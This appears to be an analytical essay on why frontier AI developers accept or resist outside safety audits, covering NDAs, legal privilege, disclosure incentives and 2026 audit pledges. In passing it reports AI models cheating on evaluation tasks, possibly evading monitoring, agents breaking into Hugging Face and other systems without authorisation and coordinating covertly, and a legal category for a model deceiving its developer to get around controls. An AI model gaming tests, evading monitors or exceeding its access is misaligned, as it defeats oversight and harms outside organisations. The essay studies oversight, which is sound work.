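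METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed it.

Anthropic's own position changed around the same time. In the week METR published its review, Anthropic was already saying in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review, it said it had done so. Its stated grounds, quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, were "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than observations of current models. A document dated 9 November had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the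 threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go.

This sequence of events doesn't show that METR's review changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic had signalled the change before the review appeared, and the reason it gave was about the future, while METR had criticized July's models.

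The review also supports premise 3 less than it might seem to. Anthropic had written both versions of the report, so METR didn't discover a number that the company lacked. At most, the company had missed how much its summary would mislead readers who couldn't see the rest. Outside readers learned much more from the review than Anthropic did, and they could learn it only because METR had read the private version.

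### What the published successes leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the 2025 accounts of the government tests themselves, and mostly described flaws they had already fixed. The public record probably leaves out audits that found nothing, because they aren't newsworthy, and flaws that nobody knows how to fix, because they may be too dangerous to describe. It probably also leaves out audits whose results a developer preferred to keep quiet. The published cases show that auditors sometimes find important new flaws, but a developer can't use them to estimate how likely its next audit is to find one.

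Some audits find little. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours of testing ChatGPT Agent, the product in which CAISI found a complete attack. The two teams may have been looking for different things, but a developer that had hired only FAR.AI could have been too reassured by the result. FAR.AI's most useful contribution may have been its warning that the product relied heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure.

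Other flaws don't show up in ordinary tests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for eleven months and that this led Anthropic to downgrade a judgement it had made in February. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own August risk report. Someone who tested only the public chatbot couldn't have found it. An auditor would have had to ask where each filter was running and then check the answer against the company's logs.

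The evidence is weakest on whether audits find more flaws than the same amount of extra internal testing would. OpenAI says its biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns, some of it by outsiders. It doesn't say how many flaws each campaign found, so readers can't compare those results with the dozen or so flaws that UK AISI found.

Auditors should be compared with what the staff would find in further testing, rather than with the staff's average so far. In the invented example, suppose the staff took 4,000 hours to find their 40 flaws and the auditors took 1,000 hours to find their six new ones. The staff averaged ten flaws per thousand hours, so they look more productive. But if they found only three in their last thousand hours because they had run out of ideas, the auditors would probably be the better investment. If they found eight,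 the developer should keep its own staff testing for longer before it brings in anyone else.

A developer could test whether outside auditors have an advantage by giving a system to an audit team and to internal staff who hadn't worked on it, with the same access and hours, and then counting the serious flaws that only one team found. If the internal team did just as well, the advantage would come from being new to the system rather than from independence, and the developer could get it without showing its secrets to outsiders. Few published studies attempt this comparison.

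## Whether a developer gains by learning of a flaw

Premise 4 is that a developer is better off knowing about the flaws an auditor finds. This is easy to accept when the developer can repair the flaw cheaply before anyone gets hurt. It is less obvious when the flaw would delay a release or mainly endangers people outside the company.

### A decision rule and a worked case

A developer that cares only about its own interests should accept an audit if

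expected value of fixes + gain in trust > fee + staff time + expected leak loss + expected cost of adverse findings.

The value of fixes is what the developer saves, after repair costs, by fixing flaws its staff would have missed. Adverse findings can cost it money through delays, legal trouble and bad publicity.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a basic AI audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, so suppose the fee is $450,000. The other values are hypothetical:

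- Helping the auditors takes $350,000 of staff time.
- The auditors have a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw that the staff would have missed.
- Repairing that flaw saves the developer $10 million on average.
- The finding also costs the developer $4 million: $1.5 million from a delayed release, $1.5 million in legal costs and $1 million from bad publicity.
- The audit earns the developer $500,000 in extra business from customers who trust it more.
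- The expected leak loss is $600,000, which is fairly low because a basic audit exposes few secrets.

The developer's expected gain, in millions of dollars, is

(20% × 10) + 0.5 − 0.45 − 0.35 − 0.6 − (20% × 4) = 0.3.

It should therefore accept, but only just. The next table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Expected gain or loss | Could an NDA cause this change? |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$300,000 | |
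| Fee falls to $300,000 | +$450,000 | No |
| Fee rises to $600,000 | +$150,000 | No |
| Staff time doubles | −$50,000 | Partly, since staff have to run the controls it requires |
| Leak loss halves | +$600,000 | Yes |
| Chance of finding a flaw halves | −$300,000 | Yes, if it restricts the auditors too much |
| Repairing the flaw saves only $5 million | −$700,000 | No |
| An adverse finding costs $8 million | −$500,000 | Only the part due to publicity |
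| No gain in trust | −$200,000 | Yes, if it keeps the results secret |

Even an NDA that prevented every leak would save the developer only $600,000. That isn't enough to make the audit worthwhile if repairing the flaw saves only $5 million.

An NDA that also banned publication would save the developer another $200,000 on average, by avoiding a 20% chance of losing $1 million to bad publicity. But the developer would also lose the $500,000 gain in trust, so it would be $300,000 worse off than in the original case and would only break even. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar conflict. Letting a developer limit publication to a statement that a review took place may encourage the developer to take part, but also keeps adverse findings from the public.

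These values suit a modest product. If a model earned $10 million a day and the developer lost a week of sales to a repair, the delay would cost $70 million and the fee would hardly matter. The developer would lose much less if customers waited and bought the model a week later, or if the auditors found the flaw early enough for engineers to repair it before the planned release. The possibility of an early repair gives developers a commercial reason to let auditors in during training.

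### When a developer would rather not know

In standard decision theory, free information can't make a person worse off on average, because they can ignore it. This assumes that nobody treats them differently for having it, but courts and regulators treat a company differently if it knew about a danger.

Suppose a flaw has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of harm to people outside the company. They could recover $20 million from the developer if it didn't know about the flaw, or $60 million if it knew and did nothing. A $3 million repair would remove the danger.

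| Hypothetical case | Developer's expected cost | Other people's expected uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer doesn't know | $2 million | $8 million |
| Developer knows and repairs the flaw | $3 million | $0 |
| Developer knows and does nothing | $6 million | $4 million |

Once the developer knows of the flaw, its cheapest option is to repair it, which leaves the developer $1 million worse off than if it had not known and other people $8 million better off. A purely self-interested developer would therefore refuse this audit even if it were free and could not leak anything.

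If the developer had to pay for all $100 million of harm whether or not it knew of the flaw, ignorance would cost it $10 million on average, and finding and repairing the flaw would save it $7 million. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for flaws that mostly harm the developer, such as a bug that exposes its source code. It is much weaker for a flaw that helps someone build a biological weapon, because the victims' losses could far exceed what the developer could pay. Brundage and colleagues note that market forces may be too weak to drive safety when companies don't bear the costs they impose on others, and they see mandatory audits as a possible hedge against this.

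Ignorance also protects a company less than the example suggests. A court can find a company negligent for failing to run tests a careful company would have run. If the developer in the example had to pay $40 million for failing to look for the flaw, ignorance would cost it $4 million on average, and it would prefer to know. Refusing an audit becomes riskier as audits become normal practice. An audit can also help a developer in court because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, it documents reasonable care before any harm occurs.

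Discovering a flaw can create a duty to report it. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An auditor who found this in the developer's logs could start the 15-day deadline. Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also recognise that cooperating with companies that build on their models may involve agreements to share information about serious risks.

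### Why an NDA does not block a subpoena

After an accident, injured people can ask a court to make the developer hand over its audit reports, and can subpoena the auditor. A dated email from the auditor warning a manager about the flaw would be strong evidence that the developer knew of it.

The auditor can't refuse a subpoena merely because it signed an NDA. *Gotham Holdings, LP v. Health Grades, Incorporated* (2009), a federal appeals case, concerned documents from a private arbitration between Health Grades and Hewitt Associates. Both companies had promised to keep the documents confidential. Gotham, which was suing Health Grades separately, subpoenaed them from Hewitt. Hewitt was willing to comply, but Health Grades objected.

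The court enforced the subpoena. The confidentiality agreement already allowed disclosure in response to a subpoena, but the judges said that forbidding it would have made no difference, because "Contracts bind only the parties." An agreement between Health Grades and Hewitt not to volunteer information couldn't remove Gotham's legal right to demand it. In *Shvartser v. Lekser* (2017), a federal court in Washington likewise held that an NDA did not make a lease, or the NDA itself, privileged.

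The appeals court added that trade secrets, legal privileges and confidentiality required by law must still be respected. When a document contains a trade secret, a judge will often restrict who may read it instead of keeping it out of the case, as with the source-code rooms that patent lawyers use. Such an order can protect a developer from its rivals and still let the plaintiffs' lawyers prove what the developer knew. In the decision rule, it reduces the leak loss but leaves most of the legal cost.

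### What legal privilege can cover

A developer might try to use two main protections in American law. Attorney–client privilege covers confential communications made to get legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because of actual or expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. If a monitor was off for a week, a plaintiff can question an engineer under oath about it, even if a lawyer's memo on the subject is privileged.

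A routine safety audit is hard to fit into either category, as Capital One found after a hacker obtained the data of 106 million applicants in 2019. The bank's outside lawyers hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, and Mandiant sent them its report. According to the law firm Willkie (2020), about fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm also received it. Customers suing over the breach asked for the report, and Capital One claimed work-product protection.

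The court ordered the bank to disclose the report. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* explains that the court considered whether Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report without the prospect of litigation. Mandiant had long worked for the bank, and their earlier contracts covered some of the same services, which suggested that the report had an ordinary business purpose. A second judge upheld the order in June 2020, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*.

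A developer that commissions an audit before every release probably could not claim privilege for it, because it would want the audit even if nobody ever sued. JD Supra's *Capital One Court Sends Mixed Signals* warns that the ruling creates conflicting incentives for companies that plan ahead for security incidents, but suggests that simple precautions may let them keep the privilege. One approach is to run two investigations after an accident, one to repair the system and another to help the lawyers prepare their case. The second might be privileged, but the first, which describes the flaw and the repair, probably would not be.

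Giving a privileged report to a regulator can also end the privilege. *Merck Compelled to Disclose Documents* (Sternfield, 2012) describes how the drug company Merck gave the US government documents about its painkiller Vioxx under a confidentiality agreement. A federal judge later ruled that sharing the documents had waived any privilege, and that Merck had to give them to private plaintiffs in a securities lawsuit. Congress lets banks show privileged material to their federal supervisors without waiving privilege against anyone else. It could do the same for AI developers, which would make them less reluctant to share audit reports with officials.

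Some American courts have recognised a "self-critical analysis" privilege for companies that examine their own failings. It would suit audits well, but a developer can't count on it. The judge in *Zoom Imaging v. St. Luke's Hosp* (2007) acknowledged that some courts had used it but was wary of creating new privileges. There is a good argument for that caution, because a privilege that encourages a company to look for flaws could also stop injured people from proving that the company ignored those flaws.

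### Safe-harbour proposals

Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbour that would protect auditors and safety researchers from liability if they meet certain conditions. They worry that a developer might sue an auditor whose honest findings lowered its share price. Fear of such lawsuits might lead auditors to turn down the riskiest systems, where independent assessment matters most.

To qualify for protection, an auditor would have to test under disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. In a dispute, the auditor would have to show that it had met these conditions. The protection would also prevent developers from suspending the auditor's accounts for legitimate testing. Even without a law, developers can already promise in a contract or a public policy not to retaliate.

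This safe harbour would make audits more candid, but it wouldn't reduce the developer's own legal exposure. Some people have proposed liability shields for developers that accept audits. Brundage and colleagues take no firm position but urge caution. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way the developer couldn't plausibly have prevented, even with the best safeguards. They warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

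In the hypothetical accident, for example, the developer would accept the audit if doing so meant it would never have to pay compensation, but it would then have no financial reason to spend $3 million on the repair.

A safe harbour could instead depend on whether the developer repairs the flaw. Under its audit policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency can waive a large part of the civil penalty for a company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60. An AI law could similarly prevent plaintiffs from using an audit report to prove that a developer knew of a flaw, provided the developer met a repair deadline. That would help a developer sued over an accident that happened while its engineers were repairing the flaw. It wouldn't change the decision in the hypothetical case, where the developer avoids the audit because it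 doesn't want to pay for the repair.

A better approach there would be for courts or lawmakers to treat a developer that refuses a standard audit as if it knew whatever the audit would have found. Not knowing would then cost the developer $6 million on average, so it would rather learn of the flaw and spend the $3 million. But after an accident, it would be hard to prove what the refused audit would have found.

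### Whether companies act on published findings

A developer gains little from learning of a flaw if it doesn't act on that knowledge. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that AI companies had acted on outsiders' findings.

They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers then narrowed them down:

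1. They classified 211 as adverse findings, based on empirical evidence about an identifiable model or developer, that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks.
2. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
3. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

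A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers also found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

The test for a response is strict, so a company that didn't respond publicly didn't necessarily do nothing. It may have fixed the flaw without crediting the evaluator, or kept quiet so that attackers wouldn't learn about it. It may also have replaced the model before fixing the flaw, or had good reason to think the finding was wrong. Outsiders know that OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent only because OpenAI chose to write about it. Judging by the Belfer Center's figures alone, companies could have acted on as few as 25 of the 179 findings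 or on all of them.

Researchers could narrow that range by repeating the original tests on later models. A flaw that remained would show that any private work by the company had not fixed it, but if the flaw was gone, they still couldn't tell whether the evaluator's report was the reason.

The study also covers only published findings, so it may miss flaws that an auditor reported privately and the developer fixed before release. Private audits could have a better record than published evaluations, or a worse one because nobody outside is watching.

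Even with these limits, the study undermines any claim that publicity alone reliably makes companies account for what they did. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs could make companies respond more consistently. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full report, including confidential material, to the developer and the body that oversees its auditors. That body could ask for proof of a repair without publishing details that would help an attacker. But the developer could no longer quietly ignore the finding, which makes the audit less attractive to a developer that would have done so.

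### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

The Chinese telecoms company Huawei let reviewers in Britain examine its source code for years. The arrangement helped it sell equipment there but also produced some of the most damaging public evidence about its software.

The centre opened in Banbury in November 2010, under an agreement with the British government about the risks of using Huawei equipment in important networks. Huawei owned the centre, but a government-led board oversaw it from 2014. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes strict controls. All staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence services staff, and new recruits worked under escort until they received it, typically after six months. The centre removed one recruit who failed to get clearance. British security teams approved the centre's new building, and Huawei's headquarters approved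 the building to hold all of the company's source code. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked that the centre could operate independently of headquarters.

In 2018 the centre evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British network operators. The board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was so disorganised that reviewers couldn't be confident that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. An AI auditor has a similar problem if it can't confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use.

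Huawei did learn useful things. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) says that the company had fixed most of the specific problems in earlier quality reports and had significantly improved how it built some products for Britain. By then, reviewers had matched source code to finished software for eight product builds. They had also found that Huawei was relying on an old operating system whose mainstream support would end while Huawei's products were still in use, a problem the company had missed.

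But Huawei struggled to repair these flaws even after it knew about them. It took 18 months to start replacing the old operating system in British networks, and by December 2019 operators had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected circuit boards. When Huawei repaired some critical vulnerabilities in its broadband equipment, it introduced another major problem. Huawei had announced a $2 billion plan to transform its software engineering over five years, but the board still had no confidence that the plan would work.

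Huawei's main commercial benefit was continued access to the British market. The government's security experts said they could give even limited assurance about the company's equipment only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood. Without that understanding, they would have had less reason to accept the equipment.

In return, Huawei lost control over who learned of its flaws and when. The centre normally told the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the full details of one vulnerability so that Britain could deal with the risk first. The board's annual reports were public and had no confidential annex. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) described the 2019 report as the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security by any national government, and as strengthening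 concerns US officials had already raised. Fortune (2019) said the report came at the worst possible time for Huawei, which was under heavy American pressure. In its response to the 2020 report, quoted by IT World Canada, Huawei stressed that the board had acknowledged some progress in the company's software engineering.

Britain published no comparable annual report on the code of Huawei's main rivals, so readers couldn't tell whether Huawei's software was unusually bad or had just been examined more closely. The first AI developer to accept a deep, public audit would face the same disadvantage.

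The British reviewers described poor engineering that many kinds of attacker could exploit, and did not blame the defects on interference by the Chinese state. Their findings were therefore a reason to distrust Huawei's software regardless of the company's nationality, whereas much of the American case against Huawei concerned its ties to the Chinese government.

The order of events suggests that American sanctions, rather than the damning report, were the immediate cause of Britain's ban on new Huawei 5G equipment. In January 2020, ten months after the report, Britain still decided to let Huawei supply a limited share of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In May the United States tightened its sanctions, restricting Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. In July Britain banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them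 to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The oversight board said it had no input into the 2020 decisions.

The findings probably still made the ban more likely. The board had warned in its 2019 report that the security risks of Huawei's future products would be difficult to manage until the company fixed its engineering. American sanctions then forced Huawei to redesign products with different components. A supplier with a better engineering record might have persuaded Britain to wait and examine the new products. Huawei's loss of the British 5G market is therefore only weak evidence that an audit alone can ruin a company. It is better evidence that published findings can leave a company with less goodwill during a political dispute.

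## Customers, insurers and governments as motives for accepting an audit

Huawei put up with years of scrutiny mainly to keep selling equipment in Britain. AI developers may have similar reasons to accept an audit even if they expect to learn little from it. A customer may want evidence before signing a contract, an insurer before writing a policy and a government before allowing a release. In the decision rule, this pressure increases the trust gained from an audit or adds a loss from refusing one.

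These motives also help to test premise 1. If fear of losing secrets is the main reason developers resist audits, better protection should persuade them to accept. If they accept only under outside pressure, secrecy was at most part of the obstacle.

### When silence looks bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a seller can find it hard to withhold information about quality. Suppose five developers were audited and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Customers know the five scores but not which developer got which, and they pay according to the score they expect.

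If customers know that five developers scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on an audit, but not which developer got which score, they will assume each scored the average of 50 until someone publishes. The developers that scored 90 and 70 therefore gain by publishing. The remaining three average 30, so the one that scored 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the one that scored 30 also publishes, and customers can work out that the remaining developer scored 10.

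If companies always disclosed such information voluntarily, governments would have little need to require publication. In a 2000 study of American salad dressings, Alan Mathios found partial voluntary disclosure. Before nutrition labels became compulsory, all the low-fat dressings he examined had them, but the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat.

One reason the process can stop early is that publishing a report can reveal trade secrets. If those secrets were worth 15 points, the developer that scored 30 would be left with 15 by publishing, but would be treated as a 20 if it stayed silent. It would therefore stay silent, as would the developer that scored 10.

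Customers may also not know who has had an audit. Suppose each of the five had only a 50% chance of one, whatever its quality. Silent developers would then include many that had nothing to publish, and customers would expect a silent developer to score about

(2.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10) ÷ 3.5 ≈ 41.

Developers that had scored 30 or 10 could hide among them. The "silent exit option" in METR's four-company pilot let companies hide in a similar way.

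New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires employers to publish bias audits, has a similar weakness. A 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Employers had a lot of discretion over whether their tools fell under the law, so nobody could tell whether an employer that hadn't published an audit was breaking it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the law as one whose scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

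Customers also have to suspect bad news when a developer discloses nothing. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information. Customers must also care about the quality being audited. A company buying a chatbot may pay extra for better protection of its own data, but not for a lower chance that a stranger uses the model to plan an attack.

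### Secret evidence and a public opinion

A developer can limit the harm from publishing audit results by publishing less, but then customers have less reason to believe it. A bare statement that an audit took place won't persuade them, because a developer that scored poorly could make the same statement. Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic got much more information, but they still have to trust METR about most of the strongest evidence.

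Financial auditing eases this conflict by keeping the evidence confidential and publishing a short opinion in standard wording, so investors can quickly tell whether the opinion is clean or qualified. Investors have reason to rely on it because auditors follow standards they didn't write and can be penalized for bad audits. In the US, a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can fine or ban them, and investors can sometimes sue them.

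*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that favours AI audits, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which had approved Enron's accounts. The firm collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

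SOC 2 is a closer model for AI developers. It is a report on how well a company protects the data and systems its customers rely on. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, sets the criteria, and an independent accounting firm does the examination. Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the company's controls were well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, and lists the tests and any failures.

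The company shows the full report to customers, usually under an NDA, and can publish a shorter version called SOC 3. A bank's security team can therefore read about a failed control, while a rival sees only the auditor's overall opinion. Customers still have to check the report's scope, because the company describes its own system and chooses which products to include. The auditor may also confirm that staff reviewed access rights every quarter but not try to break into the system.

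OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 Type 2 reports, which business customers commonly request. This counts against a strong version of premise 1, because both companies let outsiders examine confidential controls when sales depend on it. But a SOC 2 auditor doesn't need to see a model's weights or training recipe, so the companies risked much less than they would in a deep safety audit.

AI safety has no equivalent set of criteria yet. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that included third-party audits and a procurement gate, which would make passing certain checks a condition of selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that these depended on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist".

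There has been some progress on products that use AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomed a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of the agents. Desai has a commercial interest in such schemes because she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance.

An insurer could read a confidential audit and adjust the premium without disclosing the findings, so the auditor's opinion wouldn't need to be public. The insurer could also lose its own money if the audit was poor.

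Some insurers have so far preferred to avoid the risk. Claims Journal was featuring a story headlined "Interest in AI Exclusions Growing With Omnipresent Risk" when it published *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). An exclusion removes a type of loss from a policy. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that refuses to cover AI has no reason to ask for an audit, although exclusions may send developers and their customers to specialist insurers that do.

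### What happened when Gujarat changed how factories hired auditors

A favourable opinion is worth little if the auditor would have given it whatever the audit found. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much auditors' honesty depends on who hires them.

The Indian state of Gujarat required certain highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state regulator, the economists randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system for two years, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

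- The economists assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to some factories to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements showed that 59% actually did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

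On those figures, the auditors passed 93 out of 100 factories. If every violation they reported was genuine, 52 of those 93, or about 56%, were over the limit. The share among all factories was 59%, so a pass was almost no evidence that a factory was within the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest people. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The largest reductions were at the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face severe penalties from the regulator.

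The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It is still a strong warning about letting a developer choose and pay its auditor. Anthropic does both in its arrangement with Accenture. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it still needs their invitation.

METR's criticisms of Anthropic show that an auditor can criticise the client that chose it. But METR depends on donors and readers who presumably value candour, whereas Gujarat's factories wanted a certificate to satisfy the regulator. The Gujarat results are therefore more worrying for audits that developers buy to meet a requirement, which may soon be the most common kind.

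Gujarat's system would be difficult to copy in AI. Random assignment could give a developer an auditor it doesn't trust with its secrets, though the developer could be allowed to object to auditors with specific conflicts of interest. Repeating the tests would expose the same material to a second team. Only a few organisations can do the deepest work. No instrument measures whether a model would deceive its developer, so two honest auditors might disagree. Central payment has none of these drawbacks and would be the easiest part to copy.

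### From NDAs to embedded evaluators

Developers had confidentiality agreements with auditors long before they offered employee-like access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes among its outside testers.

On 26 June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, done under what it called a standard NDA. OpenAI gave METR API access, a version of the model without safeguards, raw chains of thought and information about internal incidents. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said it did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

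The model cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared examples of bad behaviour, because this suggested the company would also notice worse behaviour. But METR said that checking whether future models were merely getting better at evading OpenAI's monitoring would require "deep access to internal systems".

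Within three weeks, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to a highly capable internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. The agents had already used a shared software store to communicate with one another in May and caused an outage there in early July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. METR had an NDA and a cooperative client, but OpenAI had not given it the internal access it needed to look for such signs itself.

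| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February–March | Four companies give METR access to internal models for its pilot |
| 26 June | METR publishes its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 12 September | Altman pledges employee-level access, matching an earlier pledge by Anthropic |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR has begun to receive employee-like access |
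| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four embedded assessors |
| 3 December | The White House announces a deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump said AI companies should police themselves.

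It also set no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX replaced xAI on the list. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

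None of the dates is for publishing a report. The announcement may still make it more damaging for a company to stay silent about its results. Customers now know that all six companies are supposed to have an auditor, so they are less likely to assume that a silent company hasn't had an audit.

### Whether confidentiality made the difference

The sequence is good evidence that confidentiality agreements weren't enough to get evaluators employee-like access. METR worked under them when it tested GPT-4 and again in June 2026, but didn't get that access either time. Protection improved in the meantime. For example, METR published its approach to confidential information in February 2026, and its embedded evaluators now use Anthropic's hardware. But companies had used controlled rooms and clean teams for decades, so developers could have asked for similar arrangements earlier.

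It is harder to tell whether confidentiality was necessary. The companies that gave auditors deep access in 2026 kept redaction rights or other strong protections. This is consistent with their refusing access otherwise, but a company that was going to agree anyway would also ask for protections if they were easy to get. Anthropic withheld its models' architecture even from evaluators under an enforceable contract, which suggests that its fear of leaks is real.

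Secrecy doesn't easily explain why OpenAI grants auditors narrower access than Anthropic does, since both companies have valuable secrets and both work with METR. OpenAI may consider leaks more likely or more damaging, but the companies could also differ in how much outside scrutiny they want. Confidentiality seems to explain the limits on what auditors could see and publish better than it explains why the companies accepted audits when they did.

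Several other things could explain the timing. Besides OpenAI's incident, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed an incident too. The companies were also responding to each other. Mowshowitz describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a reason outside the four premises. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". If developers promise to slow down together, each needs to know that the others are keeping the promise, and none can inspect a rival directly. An audit could therefore be worthwhile even if it never found a flaw.

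A company selling shares also has an obvious reason to show that outsiders are checking its safety work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus included a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning to investors about catastrophic risks. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Neither company said that selling shares was why it gave outsiders access.

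The US government was also applying pressure. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had welcomed a new executive order on advanced AI. Third Way, a think tank that wants compulsory vetting, argues that the White House ultimately controls releases through executive orders and export-control directives. A developer in that position may prefer to choose its own auditor rather than face an unpredictable government decision.

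Some of the change began before the Hugging Face incident. METR's four-company pilot started in February, and OpenAI was already proposing compulsory audits in June. According to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), talks about an industry standards body began after a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and before the alarm of early September. The incident probably accelerated the change. A cleaner test of premise 1 would be whether a developer with no recent incident and no planned share sale grants deep access soon after someone offers it better protection.

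### Audit duties in law

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, will soon require developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. According to the Transparency Coalition, which contributed to the bill's wording, the act also sets rules for access, record-keeping and publication of the results. California has passed two laws to support a market in audits. SB 813 has a state agency gather working groups to set standards, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

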